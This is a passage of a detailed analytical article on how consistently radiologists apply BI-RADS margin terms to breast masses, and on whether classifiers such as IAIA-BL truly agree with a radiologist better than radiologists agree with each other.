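Tomosynthesis removes much of the tissue overlap. *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis (DBT) Guidance*, which Lee, Destounis and colleagues wrote for the American College of Radiology, explains that this gives radiologists a better view of margins. A 2014 conference abstract, *Digital breast tomosynthesis improves the accuracy of the diagnosis of circumscribed lesions*, attributes the gain in accuracy to the same effect.

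However, a mass with a clearly visible edge can still be malignant. In its guidance, the College warns radiologists not to assume that a mass is benign because tomosynthesis shows a circumscribed margin, and usually recommends an ultrasound as well. *Comparison of visibility of circumscribed masses on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis (DBT)* (Nakashima, Uematsu and colleagues, 2016) covers 71 well-circumscribed masses, 19 of which were malignant.

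### Agreement when tissue does not overlap

If overlapping tissue were the main cause of disagreement, radiologists should agree much better on ultrasound, where each image shows a thin slice through the breast and tissue outside that slice does not lie across the mass as it does on a mammogram. Ultrasound readers also can't confuse an obscured margin with an indistinct one, because the ultrasound margin terms (circumscribed, indistinct, angular, microlobulated and spiculated) don't include "obscured."

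Agreement on ultrasound margins is still low. In *Observer agreement using the ACR breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS)-ultrasound* (2007), four radiologists described 314 lesions, and margin had the lowest kappa of the six descriptive categories, 0.32. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, 2013), two radiologists described 245 lesions that could not be felt, and margin again had the lowest kappa, 0.33. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*, five readers assessed both types of image, and their kappa for margins was 0.40 on ultrasound and 0.48 on mammograms.

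In the 2007 and 2013 ultrasound studies, the readers worked from still images, whereas a radiologist in a clinic can move the probe to get a better view. The lesions in the 2013 study were also small, averaging 9.6 millimeters in length. These results show that margin kappas can be this low without overlap, but because ultrasound has its own difficulties, they don't prove that overlap is harmless on mammograms.

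Breast CT allows a closer comparison, because radiologists can describe its images with the mammographic terms. For *Potential Use of American College of Radiology BI-RADS Mammography Atlas*, Jung, Kuzmiak and colleagues (2017) asked four radiologists to describe 34 lesions, including 24 masses, on CT scans viewable in three planes. The radiologists could choose from all five margin terms in the 2013 edition. Kappa was 0.455 for margin and 0.39 for shape, and neither was higher than the 0.48 reported for each on mammography in 2006.

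None of the four readers used breast CT in daily practice, and they had trained on only five cases. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few masses. Even so, the result shows no sign of the large improvement expected if overlapping tissue caused most of the disagreement.

Agreement seems to be better on MRI, which also avoids overlapping tissue. Zarcaro and colleagues cite an earlier MRI study that found "substantial" agreement on margins, meaning a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80. Their own readers reached a kappa of 0.566 on contrast-enhanced mammography, which, unlike MRI, flattens the breast. However, the lists of margin terms were short for both techniques. Readers of contrast-enhanced mammograms chose only among circumscribed, irregular and spiculated.

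The highest kappa for ultrasound, 0.67, also comes from a study that gave readers few options. Elverici and colleagues cite this 2006 study by Berg and colleagues, in which readers only had to decide whether a margin was circumscribed.

| Technique | Study | Margin terms available | Kappa for margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | *Observer agreement using the ACR breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS)-ultrasound* | 5 | 0.32 |
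| Ultrasound | Elverici and colleagues | 5 | 0.33 |
| Ultrasound | *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* | 5 | 0.40 |
| Breast CT | Jung and colleagues | 5 | 0.455 |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography | Zarcaro and colleagues | 3 | 0.566 |
| Ultrasound | Berg and colleagues (2006) | 2 | 0.67 |

Kappa is higher in the studies with fewer margin terms, though these studies also differ in their readers and cases. Elverici and colleagues argue that disagreement among the four non-circumscribed terms is not a problem, since any of them makes a mass suspicious. That is reasonable, but their two readers also disagreed about which lesions were suspicious. Kappa for placing a lesion in category 3, "probably benign," was only 0.42, and every other category they could choose was suspicious or worse.

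### Edges that fit more than one term

Radiologists using BI-RADS choose one margin term per mass, but an edge can be sharp on one side, hidden on another and blurred in between. The American College of Radiology's *BIRADS Atlas Preface* notes that glandular tissue partly hides many margins. Under its rules for mixed edges, the choice of term depends on what each part of the edge looks like and how far it extends, and radiologists judge both by eye.

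Small errors in estimating how much of a mass's edge is hidden behind normal tissue cause disagreement mainly when the hidden share is near the 25 percent threshold. The edge of a round mass 10 millimeters across is about 31 millimeters long, so a reader has to judge whether the hidden part is longer than about 8 millimeters. If the true hidden share is 22 percent, the mass is circumscribed. But if readers' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, each reader will call the mass circumscribed only about 65 percent of the time, and two readers will choose the same term 54 percent of the time. If the hidden share is 5 percent and estimates vary by the same amount, two readers will choose the same term 99 percent of the time.

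"Indistinct" has no such threshold, so the choice between "circumscribed" and "indistinct" can depend on whether a reader notices one very short blurred stretch.

Some terms for shape and margin have also been too similar. Radiologists using the 2003 edition could describe a mass as "lobular" in shape and "microlobulated" in margin, and both terms refer to an undulating outline. The 2010 Brazilian study used "microlobulated", a margin term, to describe a shape.

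The College has tried to solve this problem twice. In the 2013 edition, it dropped the shape term "lobular" and kept "microlobulated." In the 2025 version, it dropped "microlobulated" and brought back the shape term as "lobulated."

### Readers who apply the terms differently

Repeat readings help separate a reader's own inconsistency from lasting differences between readers. The two readers in Elverici and colleagues' study described all 245 lesions again after two months. Kappa for margin was 0.71 between one reader's first and second descriptions and 0.83 between the other's, compared with 0.33 between the two readers.

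Subtracting kappa from 1 gives disagreements as a share of the number expected by chance. The two readers disagreed with each other 67 percent as often as expected by chance, but with their own earlier answers only 29 and 17 percent as often. If both had understood the terms the same way, they should have disagreed with each other about as often as with themselves. By this rough estimate, inconsistency within readers accounts for about a third of the disagreement, and lasting differences between them account for the rest.

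In *Observer agreement using the ACR breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS)-ultrasound*, one of the four radiologists reread the cases after a month, and the two readings agreed on margin with a kappa of 0.64. By the same calculation, about half of the disagreement in that study comes from lasting differences between the radiologists.

These gaps are wider than the one Baker, Kornguth and Floyd found on mammograms in 1996, when one reader reread 60 cases. Ultrasound and mammography may differ in this respect, but the ultrasound studies are larger and report margins separately. Their results weaken the argument that most disagreement comes from lesions any reader would find ambiguous.

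*How to improve your breast cancer program*, a review of BI-RADS, also suggests that radiologists interpret the system in their own ways. It notes that studies consistently find that radiologists agree more with their own earlier readings than with those of other radiologists.

Experience does not seem to reduce this disagreement. In the 2017 study by Lee and colleagues, radiologists with ten or more years in practice agreed no better than those with fewer. Jung and colleagues also found no effect of experience, but with only four readers they had little chance of detecting one.

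Radiologists may disagree about margins partly because of the feedback they get. After a biopsy, they can learn whether a mass was cancer, but they may never learn whether a colleague would have chosen the same term for its margin. A radiologist could therefore become more accurate and more self-consistent over the years without agreeing more with colleagues on how to describe masses.

### A one-day course in the terms

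Training can provide the missing feedback. In September 1999, Berg and colleagues gave general radiologists a one-day BI-RADS course, which they reported on in 2002. According to AuntMinnie, 27 radiologists took part, and Berg prepared a 54-case quiz. The lesions were too small or soft to feel, and Berg chose them as pure examples of individual features, such as a particular kind of mass margin. Each slide was centered on the lesion, so the radiologists didn't have to search for it.

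The participants took a quiz at the start of the day, in which they described each lesion and gave a final assessment, and took it again after a lecture. Three experienced breast imagers, Carl D'Orsi, Valerie Jackson and Lawrence Bassett, also read the cases.

| Kappa between readers | Participants before the course | Participants after the course | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of masses | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
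| Form of calcifications | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Final assessment | 0.31 | 0.45 | – |

The experts' value of 0.57 is for mass margins and asymmetries, so it may not be strictly comparable with the participants' values. If it is comparable, the course closed about a quarter of the gap between the participants and the experts in describing masses.

After the course, kappa rose by 0.14 for the final assessment, compared with 0.05 for descriptions of masses. Participants recommended biopsy for 88 percent of malignant lesions, up from 73 percent, and the rate for benign lesions did not change significantly. The course seems to have taught them more about what the features imply than about how to name them.

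On final assessments, 65 percent of participants moved closer to the consensus, 22 percent did not change and 13 percent moved further away. Those percentages match groups of 15, 5 and 3 radiologists, so the analysis probably covers 23 of the 27.

Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the same cases twice in a day. Two to three months later, 11 participants retook the quiz with the cases in random order, which is a better test of what they had learned. Nine still described masses and asymmetries better than before the course, but all 11 scored lower than at the end of the training day. Berg and colleagues suggested that immediate feedback had produced much of the gain.

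The experts' results suggest a limit to how much training can improve agreement. D'Orsi, Bassett and Jackson had a kappa of only 0.57 for margins and asymmetries, even though they knew the terms about as well as anyone could and the quiz left out the mixed edges that make ordinary cases difficult. D'Orsi chaired the BI-RADS committee when the 2013 edition appeared, and Bassett helped write *The ACR BI-RADS Experience*.

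The experts agreed even less about which lesions were "probably benign" (category 3), with a kappa of 0.04. They would probably disagree less in practice, because a radiologist normally chooses category 3 only after a full diagnostic examination, and the experts were judging from slides.

### Single views and missing earlier images

Each view of the breast puts different tissue in front of and behind a mass. If normal tissue hides 40 percent of the edge in one view and 10 percent in the other, a reader who has only the first view will call the margin obscured, while a reader who has both may call it circumscribed. In everyday practice, readers can disagree because they have seen different views. This can't happen in a study where all the readers see the same images, but limiting them to one view can still make more edges uncertain.

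A second view seems to help less experienced readers especially. AuntMinnieEurope's *Novice readers gain from using two-view DBT for breast lesions* describes a study in which junior and senior radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories from combinations of ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. Agreement among the junior readers was 0.61 with a side view, 0.69 with a view from above, and 0.71 with both. The senior readers agreed slightly better with a single view.

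These values are for the assessment category, so they are only indirect evidence of how a second view affects agreement on margins. They also suggest that one view from a favorable angle can be nearly as useful as two.

Earlier mammograms can help radiologists describe a margin if they show part of the edge that normal tissue now hides. But they mainly help show whether a mass is new or growing, which affects the final assessment rather than the margin term. BI-RADS v2025 separates change over time from description more consistently. According to the American College of Radiology, it dropped the term "developing asymmetry" because none of the other descriptive terms included change over time.

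The 2025 version also splits category 0, "incomplete," into patients who need more images and patients whose earlier images the radiologist has yet to see. Minichetti and colleagues expect this to reduce variability in reporting. It may stop some radiologists from guessing when a comparison with earlier images would answer the question, but it won't change the margin term for a mass whose edge is unclear on every image.

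### What BI-RADS v2025 changed

The most important changes for margins address the wording. The American College of Radiology gives these reasons:

| Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Radiologists now call a microlobulated margin on a mammogram indistinct | To avoid confusion with the shape term "lobulated" |
| "Lobulated" returns as a shape | To allow more nuance in describing shape |
| The restored term is "lobulated," not "lobular" as in 2003 | To avoid confusion with lobular cancer, a type of breast cancer |
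| On MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography, "indistinct" replaces "irregular" as a margin term | To avoid using "irregular" for both shape and margin, and to match the other techniques |

The new version also allows radiologists to call a lesion a mass from a single tomosynthesis view if that view shows all the required features. The 2013 version required them to see it on two views. More lesions may therefore qualify as masses and need a margin term, including some that are hard to see on the other view.

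A margin sometimes looks obscured on the ordinary mammogram but circumscribed on tomosynthesis. The rule that such a margin counts as circumscribed removes another source of disagreement. Without it, one reader could reasonably report what the flattened image showed and another what the slices showed. Minichetti and colleagues expect the rule to spare some women unnecessary recalls and extra images.

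Two radiologists can still disagree about whether the edge is sharp on the tomosynthesis slices. The rule also can't help at a clinic without tomosynthesis, where the margin of the same mass would remain obscured.

Minichetti and colleagues write that removing "microlobulated" is partly meant to reduce variation between readers. The change could also cause some new inconsistency for a time, because radiologists trained on earlier editions will still recognize microlobulated edges and can now properly describe the same mass as indistinct on the mammogram and microlobulated on the ultrasound. Minichetti and colleagues expect radiologists to need education and local quality checks to use the revised terms consistently.

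No published study seems to have measured whether the 2025 terms improve agreement. In a June 2026 review, Minichetti and colleagues write that the effect on clinical practice "remains to be fully defined." A commentary in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) on their review describes the new list as a way to reduce ambiguity.

Researchers could partly answer this from old data by changing every "microlobulated" label to "indistinct" and recalculating kappa, which may rise or fall when categories merge. But relabeling can't show which of those masses a reader would now call lobulated in shape and circumscribed in margin. To learn that, researchers would need the same readers to describe the same masses with both lists, preferably some months apart.

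### Whether tomosynthesis improves agreement

Studies of tomosynthesis have mostly measured agreement on findings other than margins. In *A comparison between digital breast tomosynthesis and full-field digital mammography* (2015), three radiologists read ordinary mammograms of 37 breast cancers and, six months later, tomosynthesis images of the same cancers. Across the two techniques, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 for the type of lesion and from 0.48 to 0.69 for the final assessment. The study concluded that tomosynthesis on a prototype machine was about as reliable as ordinary mammography and better at detecting cancer.

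The readers described more of the lesions as masses on tomosynthesis. On the view from above, they reported a mass without calcifications in 57 of 103 readings (55 percent), compared with 41 of 90 (46 percent) on ordinary mammograms. This fits the idea that removing overlapping tissue reveals borders. But all the lesions were cancers, and the readers knew it, so the study provides little evidence about how well readers tell benign-looking edges from suspicious ones.

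Dibble (2018), in *Tomosynthesis increases confidence*, reports a clearer benefit for architectural distortion, in which the normal pattern of breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. With tomosynthesis, readers varied less in detecting distortion and were more confident. Tomosynthesis may help more with distortion than with mass margins because distortion often consists of thin lines that overlapping tissue can hide or imitate.

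Tomosynthesis can also bring readers closer together in accuracy. In a study of masses, asymmetries and distortions, six radiologists' areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 with ordinary mammograms and from 0.88 to 0.94 with tomosynthesis. This is not a measure of agreement, however, because readers with similar accuracy can make mistakes on different lesions.

The Malaysian study is still the most relevant evidence on margins themselves. Its readers could consult tomosynthesis images, yet one of them called many more masses circumscribed than the other two did, so the readers did not share a threshold even with those images available.

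## The claim that a classifier agrees with a radiologist better than radiologists agree with each other

Some researchers use the published kappa values between radiologists as a benchmark for software. They train a classifier, a program that assigns one of several labels to an image, and measure how well its labels match a radiologist's. If that kappa is higher than two radiologists usually reach with each other, the classifier seems to describe masses at least as well as a radiologist would.

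The clearest example is IAIA-BL ("interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions"), a classifier of mass margins from Duke University. Its developers described it in a journal article, *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), and in a preprint, *IAIA-BL*. The preprint reports a kappa of 0.74 between the classifier and one radiologist, and compares this with published kappas between radiologists of 0.61 to 0.65 (Baker, Kornguth and Floyd), 0.58 (Rawashdeh and colleagues) and 0.48 (Lazarus and colleagues).

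### How IAIA-BL classifies a margin

IAIA-BL starts from a section of the mammogram containing the mass and some surrounding tissue. A neural network turns this section into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 512 numbers. Most of the network comes from VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network that had learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs.

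The program then compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are example patches that it selected from its training images. The final version has four prototypes for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct and four for spiculated. A spiculated prototype, for instance, might show a few lines radiating from a mass. The formula for the comparison is:

similarity = log[(distance + 1) / (distance + ε)]

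The distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two patches' 512 numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 3 gives about 0.3. For each prototype, the program averages the nine highest similarities among the 196 patches, so that several parts of the edge can contribute to the result.

Next, the program combines the 11 averages into three scores, one for each margin term, and converts the scores into probabilities. It also uses the three scores to estimate the chance of cancer:

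malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^−[(malignancy score − 155) / 100])

Suppose a mass scores −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 10 for spiculated. Its malignancy score is 160 + 50 + 60 = 270, and the estimated probability of cancer is 76 percent. If the circumscribed and spiculated scores were swapped, the malignancy score would be −170 and the estimated probability about 4 percent.

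A high indistinct score lowers the estimate, although BI-RADS treats an indistinct margin as suspicious. Both can be right because most indistinct masses are benign, but the risk of cancer is still high enough to need a biopsy.

### The aim of reasoning that a radiologist can check

The comparison with human kappa values takes up only a few sentences of the preprint. The developers were mainly trying to build a classifier whose reasoning a radiologist could check, and they describe their models as "decision aids, rather than decision makers."

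Confounding occurs when a network reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. It might, for example, learn to recognize the machine that took the image instead of the signs of disease. To discourage this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 training images, and the training process penalized prototypes that responded to anything else.

This seems to have worked. On average, 94 percent of the area that most strongly activated IAIA-BL's prototypes lay within the lesion. For an ordinary VGG-16 network, the figure was 45 percent by one common method of estimating which areas mattered and 53 percent by another.

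The explanations can also reveal mistakes. In one case, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its explanation highlighted only the smooth upper part of the edge. A radiologist who saw that the program had missed the spicules at the bottom would know to reject the answer. This is an advantage over a program that gives only a label, however IAIA-BL compares with radiologists.

### How the developers measured agreement

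The Duke data consisted of 1,136 mammographic images from 484 patients. Four radiologists drew boxes around the masses, but only one labeled the margins. That radiologist's labels were treated as correct in both training and testing.

The developers removed every image with an obscured or microlobulated margin, which left 516. They used 438 to develop the classifier and 78 to test it, and no patient's images appeared in both groups. IAIA-BL's label matched the reference label for 83 percent of the test images, or about 65 of the 78. If the test images had the same mix of margins as the full 516, chance agreement was about 0.35, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.74.

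| Margin term | Kappa between IAIA-BL and the radiologist | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Indistinct | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| Spiculated | 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

A shorter paper, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, states that this agreement "is greater than the agreement of physicians with each other." That is correct for the numbers it cites. Its choice of studies doesn't look slanted either, since it leaves out both Berg's low value of 0.40 and the 0.66 from the Brazilian study.

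In one part of the preprint, the developers claim only that IAIA-BL was better at "mimicking our annotator" than radiologists typically are at agreeing with one another. An annotator is a radiologist whose labels are used to train or test a classifier. In the conclusion, they make the stronger claim that the network "performs comparably with radiologists" at classifying margins. That claim depends on whether the human studies and the Duke test measured the same thing.

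### Leaving out the hardest terms

IAIA-BL had an easier list of margin terms, with only three options instead of the five available to radiologists in the three human studies. The readers in *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* agreed least on the two missing terms, "obscured" and "microlobulated."

The developers had sensible reasons for leaving them out. The 41 microlobulated margins were too few to train on. There were 579 obscured margins, but an obscured margin is little help in judging whether a mass is malignant and usually means that the patient needs more images. Still, the exclusions removed 55 percent of the images, including many on which radiologists would have been most likely to disagree.

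An overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for single terms, so combining the 2006 readers' values using weights from the Duke labels gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter.

| Margin term | Images in the Duke data | Weight with five terms | Weight with three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 171 | 19% | 34% |
| Obscured | 579 | 37% | – |
| Indistinct | 220 | 23% | 38% |
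| Microlobulated | 41 | 5% | – |
| Spiculated | 125 | 15% | 28% |
| **Estimated kappa between radiologists** | | **0.41** | **0.54** |

The estimated kappa between readers is about 0.41 with all five terms and about 0.54 with the three that the developers kept. Both calculations use the same reader agreement on each term, so the difference of 0.13 comes entirely from leaving out two terms.

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured how well radiologists agree on the Duke images. It assumes that the 2006 readers would have agreed on each term equally well there, and that they would have used the terms in the same proportions as the Duke annotator. It also assumes that kappa for the remaining terms would stay the same without the other two, though it would probably change. Without "obscured" as an option, readers could no longer split between it and "indistinct," which might raise their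 agreement. But some readers would have considered a few of the remaining 516 margins obscured, and would have had to choose another category for them.

The adjustment explains only part of the result. IAIA-BL's 0.74 is 0.26 above the published 0.48 and 0.20 above the adjusted 0.54.

The missing terms also mean that IAIA-BL can't call a margin obscured, the label the annotator used for 51 percent of the original images. It would have to give such an image one of its three terms instead.

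### Learning one radiologist's habits

One radiologist labeled all the margins, so IAIA-BL could learn that radiologist's habits from 438 examples before being tested against the same radiologist's labels. The readers in the human studies had no chance to study one another's labels.

An invented example shows how much this can affect kappa. Suppose two radiologists, X and Y, label 300 masses. They agree that 100 are circumscribed and 100 are spiculated. The other 100 have a slightly blurred edge, which X always calls indistinct and Y always calls circumscribed. X and Y agree on two thirds of the masses and would agree on one third by chance, so their kappa is 0.50.

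A classifier that learned X's habits perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with X, twice the kappa between X and Y. But its kappa with Y would be 0.50, the same as X's. The classifier would add nothing to what X already does, and if Y had supplied the labels, it would have learned the opposite rule for the blurred edges.

Radiologists seem to have lasting habits of this kind, since the readers in the ultrasound study by Elverici and colleagues agreed much better with their own earlier labels than with each other. IAIA-BL's test may therefore be more like a test of how well a reader agrees with their own earlier labels than a test of agreement between readers.

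IAIA-BL's developers did not collect a second radiologist's labels for the 78 test images. Without them, nobody knows whether IAIA-BL matched the annotator better than another radiologist would have, or how well it would agree with a radiologist whose labels it had not learned from.

The developers did compare IAIA-BL with radiologists directly on a different task, estimating the chance of cancer for 75 of the test images. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) for the radiologists and 0.84 (0.74 to 0.94) for IAIA-BL. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The radiologists had more information than the program, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities. *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2022), Duke's announcement, says the program "did not outperform human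 radiologists."

### A small test set

The result is also imprecise because there were only 78 test images. The 95 percent interval for kappa, 0.60 to 0.86, includes the 0.61 to 0.65 attributed to Baker, Kornguth and Floyd. It also includes two higher kappas between human readers that the developers did not cite, the 0.66 from the Brazilian study and the 0.68 from the best-matched pair of Malaysian readers, which came out before the preprint.

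The classifier's lead amounts to only a few images. IAIA-BL got about 13 of the 78 images wrong, and five more errors would have lowered its kappa to about 0.64, within the range for the 1996 readers.

The true uncertainty may be larger still. The developers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test images, a method that treats each image as independent unless the researcher groups related ones. The data contain more than two images per patient on average, so some of the 78 images may show the same mass from different angles. Two views of one mass provide less information than views of two different masses.

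The interval for IAIA-BL's score lies entirely above the lower human values of 0.48 and 0.58, though only just above 0.58. Sampling error in that score therefore does not easily explain the gaps, but the human values also have errors, and Rawashdeh and colleagues used only 40 images.

### Ordinary networks that also beat the human values

IAIA-BL's high kappa did not come from its use of prototypes. The developers trained two other networks on the same images for comparison, and both did well by the same standard.

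| Classifier | Kappa with the annotator | 95% interval | Strongest responses inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 94% |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.87 | 45% or 53%, depending on the method |
| ProtoPNet | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.78 | 51% |

VGG-16 had a small advantage because the developers saved versions of it throughout training and chose the one that did best on the test images, which tends to make a score higher than it would be on new images. Even so, a standard network not specialized for margins did about as well as IAIA-BL.

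ProtoPNet, the earlier prototype-based design on which IAIA-BL builds, has a kappa of 0.64, which is above two of the three human values and within the range of the third. Yet only about half of its strongest responses were inside the lesion, and IAIA-BL's developers found that some of its "spiculated" prototypes contained healthy tissue. They concluded that neither comparison network should be used in practice. A classifier can evidently exceed the published human values while relying partly on the wrong parts of the image, so exceeding them is weak evidence that it judges margins as a radiologist does.

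### What the 0.74 does show

The result does show that a network can learn from a few hundred images how one radiologist uses three margin terms, and can apply those terms to new patients at the same institution. The agreement is far above chance, and even the lower end of the interval, 0.60, would be respectable for two radiologists.

The radiologist must also have chosen labels fairly consistently, because no program could have predicted haphazard labels this well from the images. Another radiologist might still have followed a different pattern.

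For the developers' purpose, the most important comparison is between IAIA-BL and VGG-16. They had the same kappa, and their average areas under the ROC curve were 0.951 and 0.947, so making the reasoning easier to check caused no visible loss of accuracy. Both networks were trained on the same annotator's labels and given the same test, so this comparison avoids the problems that affect the comparison with radiologists.

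### Later classifiers

No later classifier of margins on mammograms appears to have repeated the comparison with published human kappas. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) describes the Duke group's successor to IAIA-BL, designed to use prototypes that pick out finer details of the edge. The new model was tested on images from the same collection and compared with IAIA-BL and VGG-16 rather than with human kappas. It was less accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.88, against 0.95 for each of the other two.

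The classifier was weakest on indistinct margins, which also gave radiologists trouble in the studies of their agreement. Its prototypes for these margins often responded to areas outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because healthy breast tissue also has soft boundaries.

The closest parallel is in ultrasound. *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* (Carrilero-Mardones, Parras-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on 600 lesions and tested it on another 149. One radiologist with more than 30 years of experience had described all the lesions. The paper compared the classifier's kappa with averages from earlier studies of radiologists and, unlike the Duke group, included agreement between repeat readings by the same radiologist.

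| Comparison on ultrasound | Kappa for margin |
|---|---|
| Different radiologists, average of earlier studies | 0.34 |
| The same radiologist on two occasions, average of earlier studies | 0.59 |
| S-Detect, a commercial program, with one radiologist | 0.30 |
| Ordinary VGG-16 network with the study's radiologist | 0.50 |
| The new classifier with the study's radiologist | 0.58 |

The new classifier easily beat the average kappa for different radiologists, but so did the ordinary network. Only S-Detect fell short, though its kappa of 0.30 was close to that average. S-Detect is proprietary, so its training data are unknown, but it had presumably not learned from the labels of the radiologist who evaluated it. One would expect its lower kappa if much of the other programs' advantage came from learning their annotator's habits, although S-Detect was also tested on different images.

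Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that experts sometimes disagree about ultrasound images and that involving more radiologists would have been desirable. They also dropped several rare BI-RADS terms for lack of data and discarded most of the simple cysts, which are the easiest lesions to describe. Dropping the rare terms probably made the task easier and discarding the cysts made it harder, so it is hard to tell whether their sample favored the classifier.

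*BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) uses disagreement between radiologists more loosely, citing the "large inter-observer variability in describing masses" as a reason to automate the work. That is a fair reason to want a more consistent tool, but a program trained on one radiologist's labels would be consistent only in applying that radiologist's version of the terms.

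Kappa is also used to show that a dataset's labels are reliable. *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,379 mammographic images with labels for margins and many other features, and reports a kappa of 0.82 between radiologists. This is well above any of the published values for margins, but it covers the labels as a whole. It is also unclear how the kappa was obtained, because it is given for "the three radiologists," whereas nine radiologists each labeled a separate set of cases and a two-person team then reviewed the labels. If it compares the original labels with the reviewers' judgments, and the reviewers could see those labels, it is probably higher than it would be for independent readings.

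A more direct approach is to have radiologists and software read the same images. For *OncoVision* (2025), a program that identifies features of masses and other findings, radiologists completed a ten-item report on each case without seeing one another's answers. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) gave mammograms from 179 women to three radiologists and four general-purpose AI models current in early 2026. They asked for a BI-RADS category but did not ask about margins.

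On ordinary mammograms, the three radiologists chose the reference category 57 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 31 to 45 percent for the models. On whether to recommend a biopsy, the radiologists were right 85 to 90 percent of the time and the models 61 to 75 percent. Two other radiologists had set the reference categories, and the models and the three radiologists got the same short guide to BI-RADS. Unlike IAIA-BL, the models did not get hundreds of examples labeled by the person whose answers they would be scored against.

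## What a fair human benchmark for a margin classifier requires

For a fair comparison, radiologists and the classifier must label the same masses from the same images, using the same list of terms. Researchers can then use the same formula to calculate kappa for every pair of radiologists and for the classifier paired with each radiologist. If the human figure comes from another study, differences in the masses, terms or formula could explain a gap between the human and classifier values.

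The radiologists should also not have labeled the training data, because the classifier would have learned their habits. Three radiologists is a sensible minimum, because two provide only one pair to compare, and that pair may agree unusually often or unusually rarely.

### A comparison on the same tissue slides

*Deep Learning-Based Grading of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in Breast Histopathology Images* (Wetstein, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2020) applies most of this design to a different task. Two pathologists and a pathology assistant independently graded 2,187 ductal carcinoma in situ lesions on microscope slides from 109 patients, on a scale from 1 (least abnormal) to 3 (most abnormal). The researchers trained a neural network on the lesions from 59 patients, then had it grade 1,001 lesions from the other 50.

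The table gives the kappa for each pair on those 1,001 lesions. The researchers used a weighted kappa that penalizes a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

| | Observer 2 | Observer 3 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Observer 2 | – | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Observer 3 | – | – | 0.40 |

Average agreement is 0.50 between observers and 0.58 between the network and the observers. Replacing each observer with the network in turn shows that the network's higher average depends entirely on observer 1.

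| Panel of three | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The three observers | 0.50 |
| Network instead of observer 1 | 0.45 |
| Network instead of observer 2 | 0.57 |
| Network instead of observer 3 | 0.64 |

The training label was the grade that at least two of the three observers had chosen, or grade 2 if all three differed. The kappa of 0.81 with observer 1 therefore does not mean that observer 1 alone supplied the labels.

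The majority vote may still have followed observer 1 more often than the others, since observer 1 agreed better with each colleague than those colleagues did with each other. The training procedure may also have contributed, because it used equal numbers of lesions of each grade although grade 2 was by far the most common. This probably led the network to assign grades 1 and 3 more often. The network assigned grade 2 to 51 percent of the test lesions, close to observer 1's 48 percent, while observers 2 and 3 chose it for 69 and 75 percent.

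The network's lead over the observers was also not robust. When Wetstein and colleagues trained the network five times, its average kappa with the observers fell slightly, to 0.56. When they compared one overall grade per patient instead of one per lesion, the average kappa was 0.75 between observers and 0.74 between the network and the observers.

All three observers had helped to label the training lesions, so the study can't show how well the network would agree with a pathologist whose grades were not used to train it.

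### Readers who did not supply the training labels

An older mammography study did include such readers. In *Breast Density Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Wu, Geras and colleagues trained a network to sort mammograms into the four BI-RADS categories of breast density, which describe how much of the breast is fibroglandular tissue. The training labels came from radiologists' routine reports. The network, a medical student, a trainee radiologist and a senior radiologist then classified 100 test examinations.

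| | Label from the routine report | Student | Trainee | Senior radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Student | 0.41 | – | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Trainee | 0.55 | 0.65 | – | 0.43 |
| Senior radiologist | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |

Against the labels from the reports, the network's kappa was 0.61 and the readers' averaged 0.45, but the network had been trained on a very large number of labels from the same source. Its average kappa with the three readers was 0.54, compared with 0.52 among the readers, so its lead falls from 0.16 to 0.02.

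These averages are imprecise because they come from only 100 examinations and three readers of very different experience. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the network's apparent advantage came from learning how radiologists at that institution assign density categories.

### How high a perfect classifier could score

Even a classifier that always chose the correct term would not have a kappa of 1 with a radiologist, because the radiologist sometimes makes mistakes. A simple model shows how high its kappa could be.

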